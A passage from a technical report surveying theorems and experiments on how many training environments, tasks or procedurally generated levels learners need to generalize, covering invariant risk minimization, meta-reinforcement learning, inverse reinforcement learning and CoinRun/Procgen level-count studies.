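The general argument works the same way. To exploit d_s spurious features, the learner needs d_s weights. Each environment adds one equation, because the mean of the weighted sum divided by its variance must equal the same constant in every environment. With d_s environments or fewer, there are at least as many unknowns as equations, and a solution exists as long as the environments' means are linearly independent. With d_s + 1 environments, the only solution is generally to set every weight to zero.

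Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the best solution under IRM is the invariant predictor if and only if the number of environments, E, is greater than the number of spurious features, d_s. Otherwise, a predictor that uses both invariant and spurious features also satisfies IRM's invariance constraint, and IRM selects it because the extra information lowers its training error.

With at most d_s environments, some predictor passes the test using only spurious features, and it makes fewer errors than the invariant predictor wherever its mixture of those features is a strong enough cue. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' numerical examples, such predictors persisted until there were on the order of d_s − r environments.

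This is far more demanding than eliminating a finite list of single-feature proxies, where the number of levels grows only logarithmically. Here the proxies are all weighted mixtures of d_s features, which form a continuous family, and each environment removes only one dimension from that family.

### Removing spurious dimensions in rounds

For any given mixture, IRM checks only one equation per environment, but an environment contains much more information. Among examples with the same label, a thousand features have a thousand means but 500,500 variances and covariances (a covariance measures how two features vary together).

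Chen and colleagues use this information in an algorithm called iterative feature matching. The learner has to know r in advance, and proceeds as follows:

1. Take a small group of environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the largest possible set of perpendicular directions along which the covariances are the same in every environment of the group.
3. Project the data onto those directions and discard the rest.
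4. Repeat with a new group until r dimensions remain, then train an ordinary classifier on them.

The algorithm keeps all the invariant features in every round because their covariances never change and it takes the largest possible set.

A rough count shows why each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions. Suppose m spurious dimensions remain and k of them survive the round. Choosing k directions in m dimensions means setting about k × m numbers. Each environment in the group imposes about k × k equations, because all the covariances among the k directions have to match. The equations therefore outnumber the adjustable numbers once the group has more than about m/k environments. If k is half of m, that is about two environments, however large m is, so a group of roughly constant size is enough to remove half of the spurious dimensions.

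By the same kind of count, matching all the environments in one round would take more than d/r environments, or more than 101 with 10 invariant and 1,000 spurious features. Splitting the environments into groups works because a spurious mixture that matches in one group is very unlikely to match in the next.

Halving 1,000 dimensions down to one takes about ten rounds. Chen and colleagues state the environment complexity as O(log d_s), meaning it grows in proportion to the logarithm of d_s, but this omits some further logarithmic factors. In the lemma behind the theorem, the size of each group also grows with log d_s, so the total would grow like the square of the logarithm. That is still far slower than d_s, but the constants are unspecified, so the theorem gives no exact number for 1,000 features.

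The logarithm depends on an assumption about covariances. In the original model, the spurious features are independent given the label, and only their common variance changes between environments. Chen and colleagues let each environment's spurious covariance matrix be any fixed matrix, even one chosen by an adversary, plus a random matrix GGᵀ. G is a d_s × d_s matrix of independent standard normal entries, drawn anew for each environment. The random part makes it extremely unlikely that the environments line up in a misleading way.

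If the covariances did not vary across environments, only the means would distinguish spurious features from invariant ones. With d_s environments or fewer, some mixture of the spurious features would then have the same mean and variance in every environment, and no method could tell it from an invariant feature. The logarithmic result therefore requires every new environment to have its own pattern of covariances, but hospitals that use the same scanners and procedures may have very similar patterns.

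Random covariances don't help the other methods in the same way. Chen and colleagues prove that with at most d_s environments, some direction made only of spurious features still passes IRM's test. For ordinary training, they describe cases where any linear classifier that exceeds a certain accuracy in every training environment is wrong at least half the time once the spurious means change sign. If the invariant features are weak, that threshold can be only slightly above 50%.

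They also note that a simple algorithm could succeed in their model with a constant number of environments, but they call it extremely brittle because it depends on the details of the model and doesn't extend to other settings.

### Subtracting one environment from another

In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues compute directly which directions vary between environments. Their simplest method averages the measurements of all the cows in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so the differences between averages come entirely from the spurious features. E environments give E − 1 independent differences, and identifying every spurious direction requires d_s of them. The method therefore needs d_s + 1 environments, as many as IRM, but it avoids IRM's difficult optimization.

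The method needs fewer environments when there are more classes. With k kinds of animals, each kind supplies its own E − 1 differences. If these are all independent, their total, k(E − 1), must be at least d_s, so the method needs d_s/k + 1 environments, with the fraction rounded up. For 1,000 spurious features, that is 101 environments with ten classes and 11 with a hundred. The original two-class model still needs 1,001 environments, rather than the 501 this formula would give, because its camel means are mirror images of its cow means, so the second class adds no information.

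Another version needs only two environments, however many spurious features there are. It subtracts the cows' covariance matrix in one environment from that in the other, which cancels the contribution of the invariant features, and keeps the directions that the resulting matrix maps to zero. This works in the original model as long as the variance of the spurious features differs between the two environments. With unlimited data, it also works for the random covariances of Chen and colleagues, because they almost surely differ in every spurious direction. Iterative feature matching can need more environments because it only compares covariances among the directions it keeps, where positive and negative differences can offset each other.

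The subtraction method relies on finding exact zeros, so if the two variances are close and data are limited, random error makes the zero and non-zero directions hard to tell apart. In practice, Wang and colleagues therefore compare many pairs of environments and combine the results. They also applied their methods to features from trained neural networks and report consistent improvements in accuracy on the groups where the networks did worst.

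### The counts for 1,000 spurious features

The table assumes 10 invariant features and unlimited data from every environment.

| Method | Environments needed | With d_s = 1,000 | What must differ between environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, bound of Arjovsky and colleagues | more than d − r + d/r | about 1,100 | means and covariances, in general position |
| IRM, threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues | d_s + 1 | 1,001 | means and variances |
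| Subspace recovery from means, two mirror-image classes | d_s + 1 | 1,001 | means |
| Subspace recovery from means, ten classes | d_s/10 + 1 | 101 | means, independently for each class |
| Iterative feature matching | O(log d_s), with further logarithmic factors | about 10 rounds, each with several environments | covariances, at random |
| Subspace recovery from covariances | 2 | 2 | the variance of the spurious features |

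Every row has the same number of spurious features, so the differences come from the method and its assumptions about the environments. A researcher with data from ten hospitals has too few for the first four methods, may have too few for iterative feature matching, and has plenty for the last. Which assumptions hold depends on how the hospitals differ, which the researcher may not know.

### Fewer assumptions, and harder computations

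Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that the training environments are a random sample from a larger population, such as all the hospitals in a country, and that at least one available predictor has an acceptable error rate in every environment. They drop the assumption of linearity and the division of features into invariant and spurious.

Their method minimizes the error in the worst training environment instead of the average. In their example, one predictor is wrong 30% of the time in every environment, while another is never wrong in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is lower (25%), even though it does no better than guessing in half of the environments.

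The number of environments this takes is roughly proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to what Dwork and colleagues call the *domain shattering dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of environments for which, however the set is divided in two, some available predictor has low error throughout one part and high error throughout the other. If all the environments are similar enough, the dimension is 1.

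In general, the dimension is at most about the VC dimension of the predictors times log(1/α), where α here is the gap between "low" and "high" error. Linear classifiers on d features have a VC dimension of d + 1, so their worst case again grows roughly linearly with the number of features.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one IRM aims for. It ensures an acceptable error in all but a small share of new environments from the same population. A predictor that relies on grass can meet this standard if cows stand on grass in nearly every country.

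Even when two environments contain enough information, finding the answer may take too long. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) study linear regression on directly observed variables, where the learner looks for a set of variables whose best-fitting coefficients are the same in both environments. They prove that deciding whether any such set with non-zero coefficients exists is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of variables. The problem stays NP-hard even when the learner knows all the covariances exactly and the data determine the correct set.

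This is consistent with the two-environment result of Wang and colleagues, whose model gives all the spurious features the same variance, so a simple subtraction is enough. In the regression problem, variables can depend on one another in far more complicated ways. A thousand variables have 2^1000 subsets, and the proof rules out any general shortcut for searching them. Gu and colleagues offer an efficient method for problems with additional structure. It penalizes each variable according to how much predictions that include it vary across environments.

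Strict invariance can also discard useful information. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another, and camels stand on sand at the same rates. The background would help classify animals in any new environment where the rate is above 50%, but a strictly invariant predictor ignores it. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances* makes a related point about adding environments.

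*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that adding environments can only shrink the set of features that are invariant across all of them, so requiring invariance across every environment can discard features that are useful in most.

### Nonlinear predictors, missing labels and agents

The smallest counts all depend on linear models. When the measurements are a nonlinear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious features, it can agree with the invariant predictor on all but a fraction e^(−125) of the training data, which is too small to detect in any realistic dataset. In environments far enough from the training ones, the constructed predictor behaves almost exactly like one from ordinary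 training. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong about 97% of the time.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and nearly satisfies IRM's practical objective, but it does not show that training would find it. Excluding it would require training environments that cover the range of possible environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well as IRM in that case.

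*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for IRM with polynomial models, but the guarantee assumes on the order of n^p environments, where n is the number of measurements and p is the degree of the polynomial. For 1,000 measurements and degree 2, that is on the order of a million environments.

Methods that compare environments also need a record of which environment each example came from. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that clinical datasets often lack reliable records of this. Dividing the pooled data at random doesn't help, because both halves have the same statistics. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing it by an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations and destroy invariant ones.

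All these theorems are about predictors that learn from correct labels. A classifier only has to output the label, so one that uses only the invariant features can't be misled by the spurious ones. An agent also has to choose what to do with the features it detects. In CoinRun, an agent could locate the coin in every level and still run to the wall.

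## Theorems on how many tasks a reinforcement learner needs

An agent's action determines what it encounters next, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. If an agent jumps too early in CoinRun, it lands somewhere a good player would never be and has to act well from there. Theorists call each problem of this kind a *task*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the dynamics (where each action leads), the reward, and the horizon H (the number of steps). A single CoinRun level is a task. Tasks from the same source can differ in their dynamics, such as how slippery the ground is, and in their reward, such as where the coin lies.

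Errors compound from step to step. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step survives 100 steps 37% of the time. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the agent has two actions to choose from at each step, every extra step doubles the number of sequences.

### Similar tasks with a hidden common solution

*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies tasks that share states and actions and differ slightly in reward and dynamics. An older result, the Simulation Lemma, covers the easiest case. If the reward for any action differs by at most x between two tasks, and the probabilities of the next state differ by at most y, then a policy's total reward over H steps differs by at most H(x + y). With 100 steps and x = y = 0.0005, the difference is at most 0.1 on a scale from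 0 to 1, so a policy that is good in one task is good in all of them. Once the differences reach about 1/H per step, the lemma guarantees nothing useful.

For such cases, Malik and colleagues define two conditions. Under *Weak Proximity*, a single policy earns nearly the best reward in every task when it begins at the starting state. Under *Strong Proximity*, the same policy must also be nearly the best from every other state, including states it would never reach by itself. For example, if one route from home to the station is open every day, Weak Proximity holds. Strong Proximity also requires that after any wrong turn, one way of continuing works every day.

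Under Weak Proximity, efficient generalization is impossible in the worst case. With |A| actions and d numerical features describing each state and action, a learner may need on the order of |A|^H or 2^d queries, whichever is smaller. A query means trying one action in one state of one task. The result holds even if the learner can sample tasks without using queries, jump to any state, and solve any single task quickly.

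The proof uses a tree in which every state offers two actions and each sequence of actions ends at a different leaf. One leaf, at a random and secret position, earns full reward in every task. Halfway down, the tree has 2^(H/2−1) branches. Every branch without the secret leaf also contains one leaf with full reward, but it is a different leaf in each task. A learner can solve any single task by searching one branch, but its solution will earn almost nothing in most other tasks.

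Nothing in the upper half of the tree shows which branch holds the secret leaf. With 60 steps, there are about 537 million branches to check. Checking them one at a time takes on the order of 2^(H/2) queries, which is fewer than the theorem's 2^H but still exponential in H.

More tasks would not help this learner. Any two tasks share only one rewarded leaf, so a learner that could see both in full would need only those two. The difficulty is in the search, as in the regression problem of Gu and colleagues.

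The tree violates Strong Proximity because the best action away from the shared path changes from task to task. When Strong Proximity does hold, and all tasks have the same deterministic dynamics, Malik and colleagues can build a good policy one step at a time. At each step, their algorithm samples n new tasks, tries every action in each, estimates the best reward still attainable afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. To lose at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

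n = (H²/ε²) ln(2H|A|/δ).

With 10 steps, four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 74,000 tasks per step. Doubling the number of actions adds only about 7,000, and the number of features doesn't appear in the formula. In the tree, the same algorithm would learn nothing from the early steps, because every branch offers full reward in every task and both actions always look perfect.

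Errors compound here too. If the shared policy is 0.01 worse than the best policy from each state, the guarantee for 10 steps weakens by 0.3. Malik and colleagues call their positive result preliminary and its setting a toy one.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, count tasks instead of queries and reach a milder conclusion. To come within ε of the policy that is best on average, a learner needs a number of tasks proportional to the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different policies, divided by ε². For a smooth policy with a fixed number of parameters, that logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This result is consistent with the tree because Ye and colleagues let the learner interact with each task a number of times that grows with the number of states, and the tree has about 2^H states.

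The policy with the best average performance across tasks may still do poorly in each one. Suppose a reward lies behind the left door in half the tasks and behind the right door in the others, and the agent can't tell the tasks apart. With one attempt, it finds the reward half the time, however many tasks it has trained on. Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. To overcome it, an agent must be able to explore a new task and adapt.

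### Estimating the distribution of tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to do this. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) uses an example in which a goal lies somewhere on a half-circle. The best agent searches along the arc on its first attempt and goes straight to the goal on later ones. The best way to search depends on where goals tend to be, so the question is how many training tasks are needed to estimate their distribution.

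Rimon and colleagues estimate the distribution with a standard statistical method, kernel density estimation:

1. Describe each of the n training tasks by d numbers, so that it becomes a point in d-dimensional space.
2. Place a smooth bump of width h on each point, and average the bumps to get an estimated density.
3. Train an agent to do as well as possible on tasks drawn from that estimate.

They prove that the agent's loss, compared with an agent that knows the true distribution, is at most proportional to the error in the estimate. That error depends on the bump width h. Wide bumps blur the distribution, while narrow ones leave gaps between the training tasks. If h is a tenth of the range in each dimension, a bump covers about a tenth of a one-dimensional space but only about a millionth of a six-dimensional one. The number of tasks needed to fill the space therefore grows exponentially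 with the number of dimensions d.

With the best choice of h, and a density that changes at a bounded rate, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/(d + 2)). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 2^(d + 2) times as many tasks, which is 8 times as many for d = 1 and 4,096 for d = 10. This is an upper bound for one method, so a better method might need fewer.

The value of d depends on how the tasks vary. In a world with 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible costs per step, a task takes 10 × 10 × 4 + 10 × 4 × 2 = 480 numbers to describe if every probability can change from task to task. If only the goal's position along an arc changes, one number is enough.

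When the tasks lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions, d′, Rimon and colleagues first find this subspace with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the tasks vary most. They then estimate the density inside it. The exponent now contains d′ instead of d, but there are extra terms for errors in locating the subspace and for any variation outside it.

A half-circle is curved, so this linear method can't reduce its two coordinates to one. In their experiments, the researchers instead used VariBAD, an existing method that compresses each task with a neural network, and added imagined tasks drawn from the estimated density. With 10 training tasks, VariBAD failed on new goals with or without the imagined tasks. With 20 or 30, the imagined tasks improved its results modestly. With 40, its results were nearly optimal without them.

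### Splitting a task into independent parts

*MAMBA* (Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2024) extends this bound to tasks made of K consecutive, independent sub-tasks, each with D degrees of freedom. Treating the whole task as one problem puts D × K in the exponent. Estimating each sub-task's distribution separately leaves only D in the exponent, while the loss grows linearly with K. If the sub-tasks differ in size, the largest one determines the exponent.

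Suppose a robot arm has to reach several hidden goals on a plane, one after another. Each goal has two coordinates, so D = 2. The table shows how many training tasks would reduce the error term to 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Goals (K) | Degrees of freedom in total | Tasks, all goals estimated together | Tasks, each goal estimated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
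| 2 | 4 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 billion | 10,000 |

The last column stays constant because every training task includes one example of each goal and the table uses a fixed average loss per goal. If the total loss must stay at 0.1, each of four goals can contribute only 0.025, and separate estimation takes about 2.6 million tasks.

Rimon and colleagues tested this problem with a simulated arm. VariBAD, which reconstructs the whole sequence of events at every step, averaged 474 points with one goal, 47 with two and almost none with three. Their own system, MAMBA, predicts only one step ahead and can focus on the current goal. It earned 656 points with one goal, 286 with two, 325 with three and 78 with four.

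These scores support the theorem only indirectly, because the theorem is about the number of training tasks and the two systems differ in many other ways. A closer test changed only the length of VariBAD's reconstruction window. In a sequence of five rooms, using a short window raised VariBAD's score from 0.9 to 15.1, with wide variation between runs, while MAMBA scored 113.

The theorem also assumes that the sub-tasks vary independently, which they don't in correlated training data. If the goal in the second room always lay in the same corner as the goal in the first, the theorem would not apply. Separate estimates for the two rooms would treat all 16 combinations of corners as possible, though training contained only four. An agent that trained on imagined tasks from those estimates would practice without the correlation, but only because someone had divided the problem into the right sub-tasks.

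Some learners can't exploit such a split. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang et al., 2024) derives how much data networks need for tasks with a modular structure. Ordinary networks need an amount that grows exponentially with the dimension of the task, while the amount needed by networks whose modules match the task's doesn't depend on the dimension.

### From D training tasks to D^T new ones

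Even when there are far too many possible tasks to sample, a learner may be able to sample the parts they are built from. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider tasks with T steps and D options at each step, which gives D^T possible tasks. Here D counts options instead of degrees of freedom. They prove that D ln(100DT) randomly chosen tasks can be enough to learn them all.

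The number comes from the elimination formula for a list of proxies. A random task contains a given option at a given step with probability 1/D, and there are DT combinations of option and step. Putting p = 1/D, M = DT and δ = 0.01 into the formula gives D ln(100DT). With ten options and five steps, 86 training tasks cover all the parts of 100,000 possible tasks. With ten options and ten steps, 93 training tasks cover all the parts of 10 billion possible tasks.

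The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each training task. At test time, the learner sees some solved examples of the new task and uses them to identify the option at each step. It learns from correct answers, so this is supervised learning, without rewards or exploration.

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested the result on parity problems. Each task has a secret set of k positions in a string of d binary digits, and the answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, sees solved examples and must then give the answer for a new string. When it gave only the final answer, it did little better than chance on new tasks. When it also wrote the running result after each secret position, each step became a choice among d positions, and it could learn the steps separately.

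With strings of 15 digits, about 122 training tasks were enough for more than 95% accuracy on new tasks, whether the secret set had three positions (about 500 possible tasks) or seven (about 6,500). In a separate arithmetic test, training on a few hundred tasks generalized to a family of more than 33 million. For chains of word translations, the number of training tasks required grew linearly with the length of the chain instead of logarithmically, possibly because errors accumulated from step to step.

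Training on many tasks can still fail to produce this generalization if the tasks are poorly chosen. Strings of 10 digits with three secret positions in increasing order give 120 tasks. When the researchers removed the 20 tasks whose second secret position was 5 and trained on the rest, accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. When they instead removed every task that used both positions 4 and 6, accuracy on the removed tasks was 96.2%.

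In covering-array terms, this learner needed 1-way coverage, meaning that every option had to appear at every step, but particular pairs of options could be absent. Training on position 5 elsewhere in the sequence didn't help.

*Composition* can also make a fixed set of environments more useful for reinforcement learning. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) compares language models trained on separate reasoning environments with models trained on combinations of them. A small model's average score rose from 49.2 to 50.4 after training on 300 separate environments, to 50.8 after training on combinations of 50, and to 51.9 after training on combinations of all 300. The differences are small, but a larger model also scored higher with 50 combined environments (50.2) than with 300 separate ones (48.8).

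The number of tasks a learner needs therefore depends mainly on the size of the largest group left after the features are split into independent groups, and on whether the learner can find that split. The total number of features matters little. By the density estimate above, a learner needs about 10,000 tasks to reach a fixed loss per pair on a hundred features that split into fifty independent pairs, but about 100 million tasks for six features that it must treat as a whole.

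### Which results apply to choosing between goals

All these bounds concern competence, and an agent that earns full reward by following a proxy counts as competent. An agent that always runs right in default CoinRun therefore satisfies every guarantee above.

The coverage argument does carry over, because a learner can't separate two goals that always coincide in training, just as it can't recover an option that never appears there. The benefit of decomposition also carries over if the features that distinguish the goals vary independently.

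Research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour, directly addresses the choice between goals. It assumes an observer who looks for every reward that could explain what an agent does. Ordinary training does not search this way, so these results measure how much an observer can learn about a goal from the tasks, not whether a trained agent would adopt it.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a location x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also value a location y that lies on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one of the paper's mazes, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which also shows how much it values y relative to x.

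If the experimenter can choose any dynamics, the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. A single task can compare many pairs of states at once by letting the agent choose between the two states in each pair. With 1,024 states, ten tasks find the most rewarding state and ten more find the least rewarding. Another seven tasks estimate every other state's reward to within 1% of the range between those extremes. In these tasks, the agent chooses between each state and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds from one task to the next.

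Two tasks can be enough if an agent's choices show how much better one action is than another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents whose choices show this because they are partly random but favour better actions. Observing such an agent in two tasks with the same reward and sufficiently different dynamics typically determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise requires at least two experts in sufficiently different tasks.

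A learner that can't choose its tasks has a weaker guarantee. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let an adversary choose the tasks while a human corrects the learner after each serious mistake. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where ε is the loss the human tolerates. This bound is polynomial in the number of features, but it doesn't limit how many tasks can pass before the next mistake. If the adversary repeats the same task forever, the learner can copy the human's first demonstration and make no further mistakes without ever learning what the human wanted.

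## Experiments on the number of training levels

The theorems give a number of levels that is enough in the worst case. To find out how many a neural network needs in practice, researchers train agents on different numbers of levels and test them on unseen levels from the same generator. In the single-player games studied this way, the generalization gap nearly closes between 1,000 and about 100,000 levels, depending on the game, the network and the training method.

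### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents on CoinRun. Eight had fixed training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode (one attempt at a level). Each agent trained for 256 million time steps. The researchers then averaged each agent's performance over 10,000 episodes, with no further training, and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

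An agent plays roughly two million episodes in that time. With 100 levels, it plays each one about 20,000 times and can memorize a route through it, but with 16,000 levels it plays each one about 125 times.

The table shows the percentage of levels solved by two networks, one with three convolutional layers (which detect patterns in images) and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
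|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues report that the small network overfits substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still overfits somewhat at 16,000. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network's success rate is less than two percentage points lower on unseen levels than on training levels. With only 2,000, it solves 90.9% of unseen levels, slightly more than the small network solves when trained on unlimited levels.

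Regularization, which discourages a network from fitting accidental details, also reduces the number of levels needed. With the training set fixed at 500 levels, the researchers tried penalizing large weights, switching off random units during training, normalizing the network's activations, and covering parts of the image with randomly coloured rectangles. All of these helped, but making the agent's actions more random helped most, although training then took twice as many steps. Combining several methods added little, which suggests that they address similar causes.

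These methods make memorization harder, but they add no evidence about the goal.

### Why training scores can rise with more levels

A larger training set is harder to memorize, so performance on the training levels should fall as levels are added. In the table, the small network's score falls from 99.5% to about 89%. In some games, however, training performance eventually rises again.

The clearest example is CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins scattered across each level. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on it for two billion steps. The average score on training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Their explanation is that the levels form an implicit curriculum, because some are much easier than others and what an agent learns on the easy ones can help with the hard ones. Unlike a memorized route, which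 is useful in only one level, a general skill raises the score on all of them, including those in the training set.

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 1 to 10,000 levels of four multiplayer games, including a cooking game and a version of capture the flag. As the number of levels increased, the generalization gap shrank in all four games, but scores on the training levels tended to fall slightly rather than rise.

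### Procgen

The Procgen experiments extended the CoinRun method to sixteen games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents strongly overfit small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Larger networks again generalized better, and the small network from the CoinRun experiments almost completely failed to learn.

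Each run lasted 200 million steps, whether the set had 100 levels or 100,000, and took about 24 GPU-hours. Four runs of each game at a single set size therefore took about 1,500 GPU-hours. Drawing another level from an existing generator takes very little compute, but measuring a whole curve takes a lot. For routine comparisons, the researchers recommended a fixed set of 500 levels, or 200 in the easy version of the games.

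Another experiment used a fixed sequence of levels instead of random ones. Agents moved on to the next level only when they completed the current one, and rarely got past the twentieth. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

A small gap between scores on training and unseen levels can also hide poor performance on both. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) proposes comparing every score with that of an agent acting at random on the same levels. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games. In Heist, the trained agents averaged 2.88 on unseen levels, while random actions averaged 3.15. Longer training raised their score on the training levels to 6.94, well above the random score of 3.54 there, but did not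 improve it on unseen levels.

The gap also depends on how the agent picks its actions in the test. A trained network assigns a probability to each action, and the tester can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, while random actions scored 1.17. Keshari examined the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven of the projects tested agents on unseen levels, and in nine of those the test code did not explicitly specify which method to use.

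### Does the number of levels depend on the number of features?

Some games need far fewer training levels than those in Procgen. MiniGrid is a set of simple grid worlds where an agent opens doors, picks up keys and looks for a target. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, found that about 1,000 levels were enough in four MiniGrid tasks. They contrast this with Ninja and Climber, two Procgen games that needed more than 10,000, and attribute the difference to the greater variability of Procgen levels.

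That explanation is plausible, but the MiniGrid and Procgen experiments differed in several ways. The MiniGrid agents received codes for the objects in a 7 × 7 area, while the Procgen agents received images. The MiniGrid agents also learned partly by imitating successful episodes and received extra rewards for exploring. They trained for 10 to 20 million steps, compared with 200 million for the Procgen agents.

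Results from RandomMazes, another simple game, suggest the opposite. Each cell of a maze is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent, and the generator varies little besides the maze's size and layout. Yet Cobbe and colleagues found a much larger gap between performance on training and unseen levels than in CoinRun. With 16,000 training levels, agents solved 99.2% of training mazes and 87.5% of unseen ones. The gap was still about one percentage point at 64,000 levels and disappeared at 128,000. Giving the agents smaller images made little difference to the overfitting.

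RandomMazes needs many times more levels than CoinRun, although its images contain fewer kinds of objects. This may be because the right move in a maze depends on the arrangement of many walls, while in CoinRun it depends mostly on the next obstacle. The maze agents could also see only the 9 × 9 area around them, so they had to remember where they had been. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been poorly suited to this.

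No published experiment appears to have measured how the required number of levels grows with the number of features a generator varies. A direct test would vary two, four, eight and sixteen features in turn in one game's generator, and find how many levels close the generalization gap each time. Many generators don't allow this because researchers can select levels only by seed. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 21 include such levels.

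The closest experiment uses Banyan, a grid world that Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built for *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. The agent has to combine objects in the right order to make a goal object. The researchers can separately vary the wall layout, the objects, and the recipe's structure, meaning which steps depend on which. They trained agents on 1 to 10,000 layouts or sets of objects, or on 1 to 256 recipe structures, and then switched them to new ones.

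The drop in success at the switch approached zero as variety increased along any of the three axes. Recipe structures had a different effect from the other two. An agent can reuse the same order of steps when the walls or objects change, but each new recipe structure requires a new order. Counting features would hide this difference, because a wall layout and a recipe structure would each count as one. Seth and colleagues varied one axis at a time, so this experiment doesn't show how much more variety is needed as more axes vary.

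### When the generator leaves something out

An unlimited supply of levels helps only with situations the generator can produce. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, by Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), tests this with four arcade games. The researchers wrote a generator for each game after studying its five human-made levels. Depending on the difficulty setting, a generator could produce roughly 10^8 to 10^24 levels. Agents trained on a new level in every episode and were then tested on the human-made levels.

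The results varied widely between games:

- In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while avoiding bullets, agents averaged 32.4 points on difficult generated levels and between 21.8 and 44.0 on the human-made ones.
- In Zelda, where the player must find a key and leave through a door, the best-trained agents averaged 4.5 points on difficult generated levels. On the human-made levels they averaged between 0.9 and 3.7, out of a possible 8 to 10.
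- In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and water, agents trained on gradually harder levels won 57% of the difficult generated levels. They won none of their attempts at the human-made levels.

All these agents had far more than 10,000 levels available. Justesen and colleagues conclude that agents can overfit to a generator as well as to individual levels, and that transfer depends heavily on the generator's design. In this report's terms, the human-made levels come from another environment. Testing on more levels from the first environment would not have revealed the failure in Frogs.

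The Frogs agents may have learned the wrong goal, or they may have lacked the skill to cross unfamiliar roads. The experiment measured scores and wins, which can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Newer counts of levels and environments

The Procgen figure of up to 10,000 levels remains the main reference point for networks trained from scratch. Recent studies have used larger sets of levels, but few have measured how many are needed to close the generalization gap. In Kinetix, a physics game in which the agent controls motors and thrusters, Seth and colleagues trained on sets of up to 65,536 random levels.

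More variety can lower the success rate of agents that keep learning as the training set changes. In Banyan, agents trained on ten sets of tasks in succession, with 100 million steps on each. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures per set, the success rate at the end of the tenth set was 94%. With 256 of each, it was 81%. The agents trained with 256 of each kept improving on the first set, from 77% to 93%, without seeing it again. The researchers suggest that the networks were refining what all the sets had in common at the expense of what was specific to each. Larger networks didn't remove the effect, and a similar plateau appeared in Kinetix.

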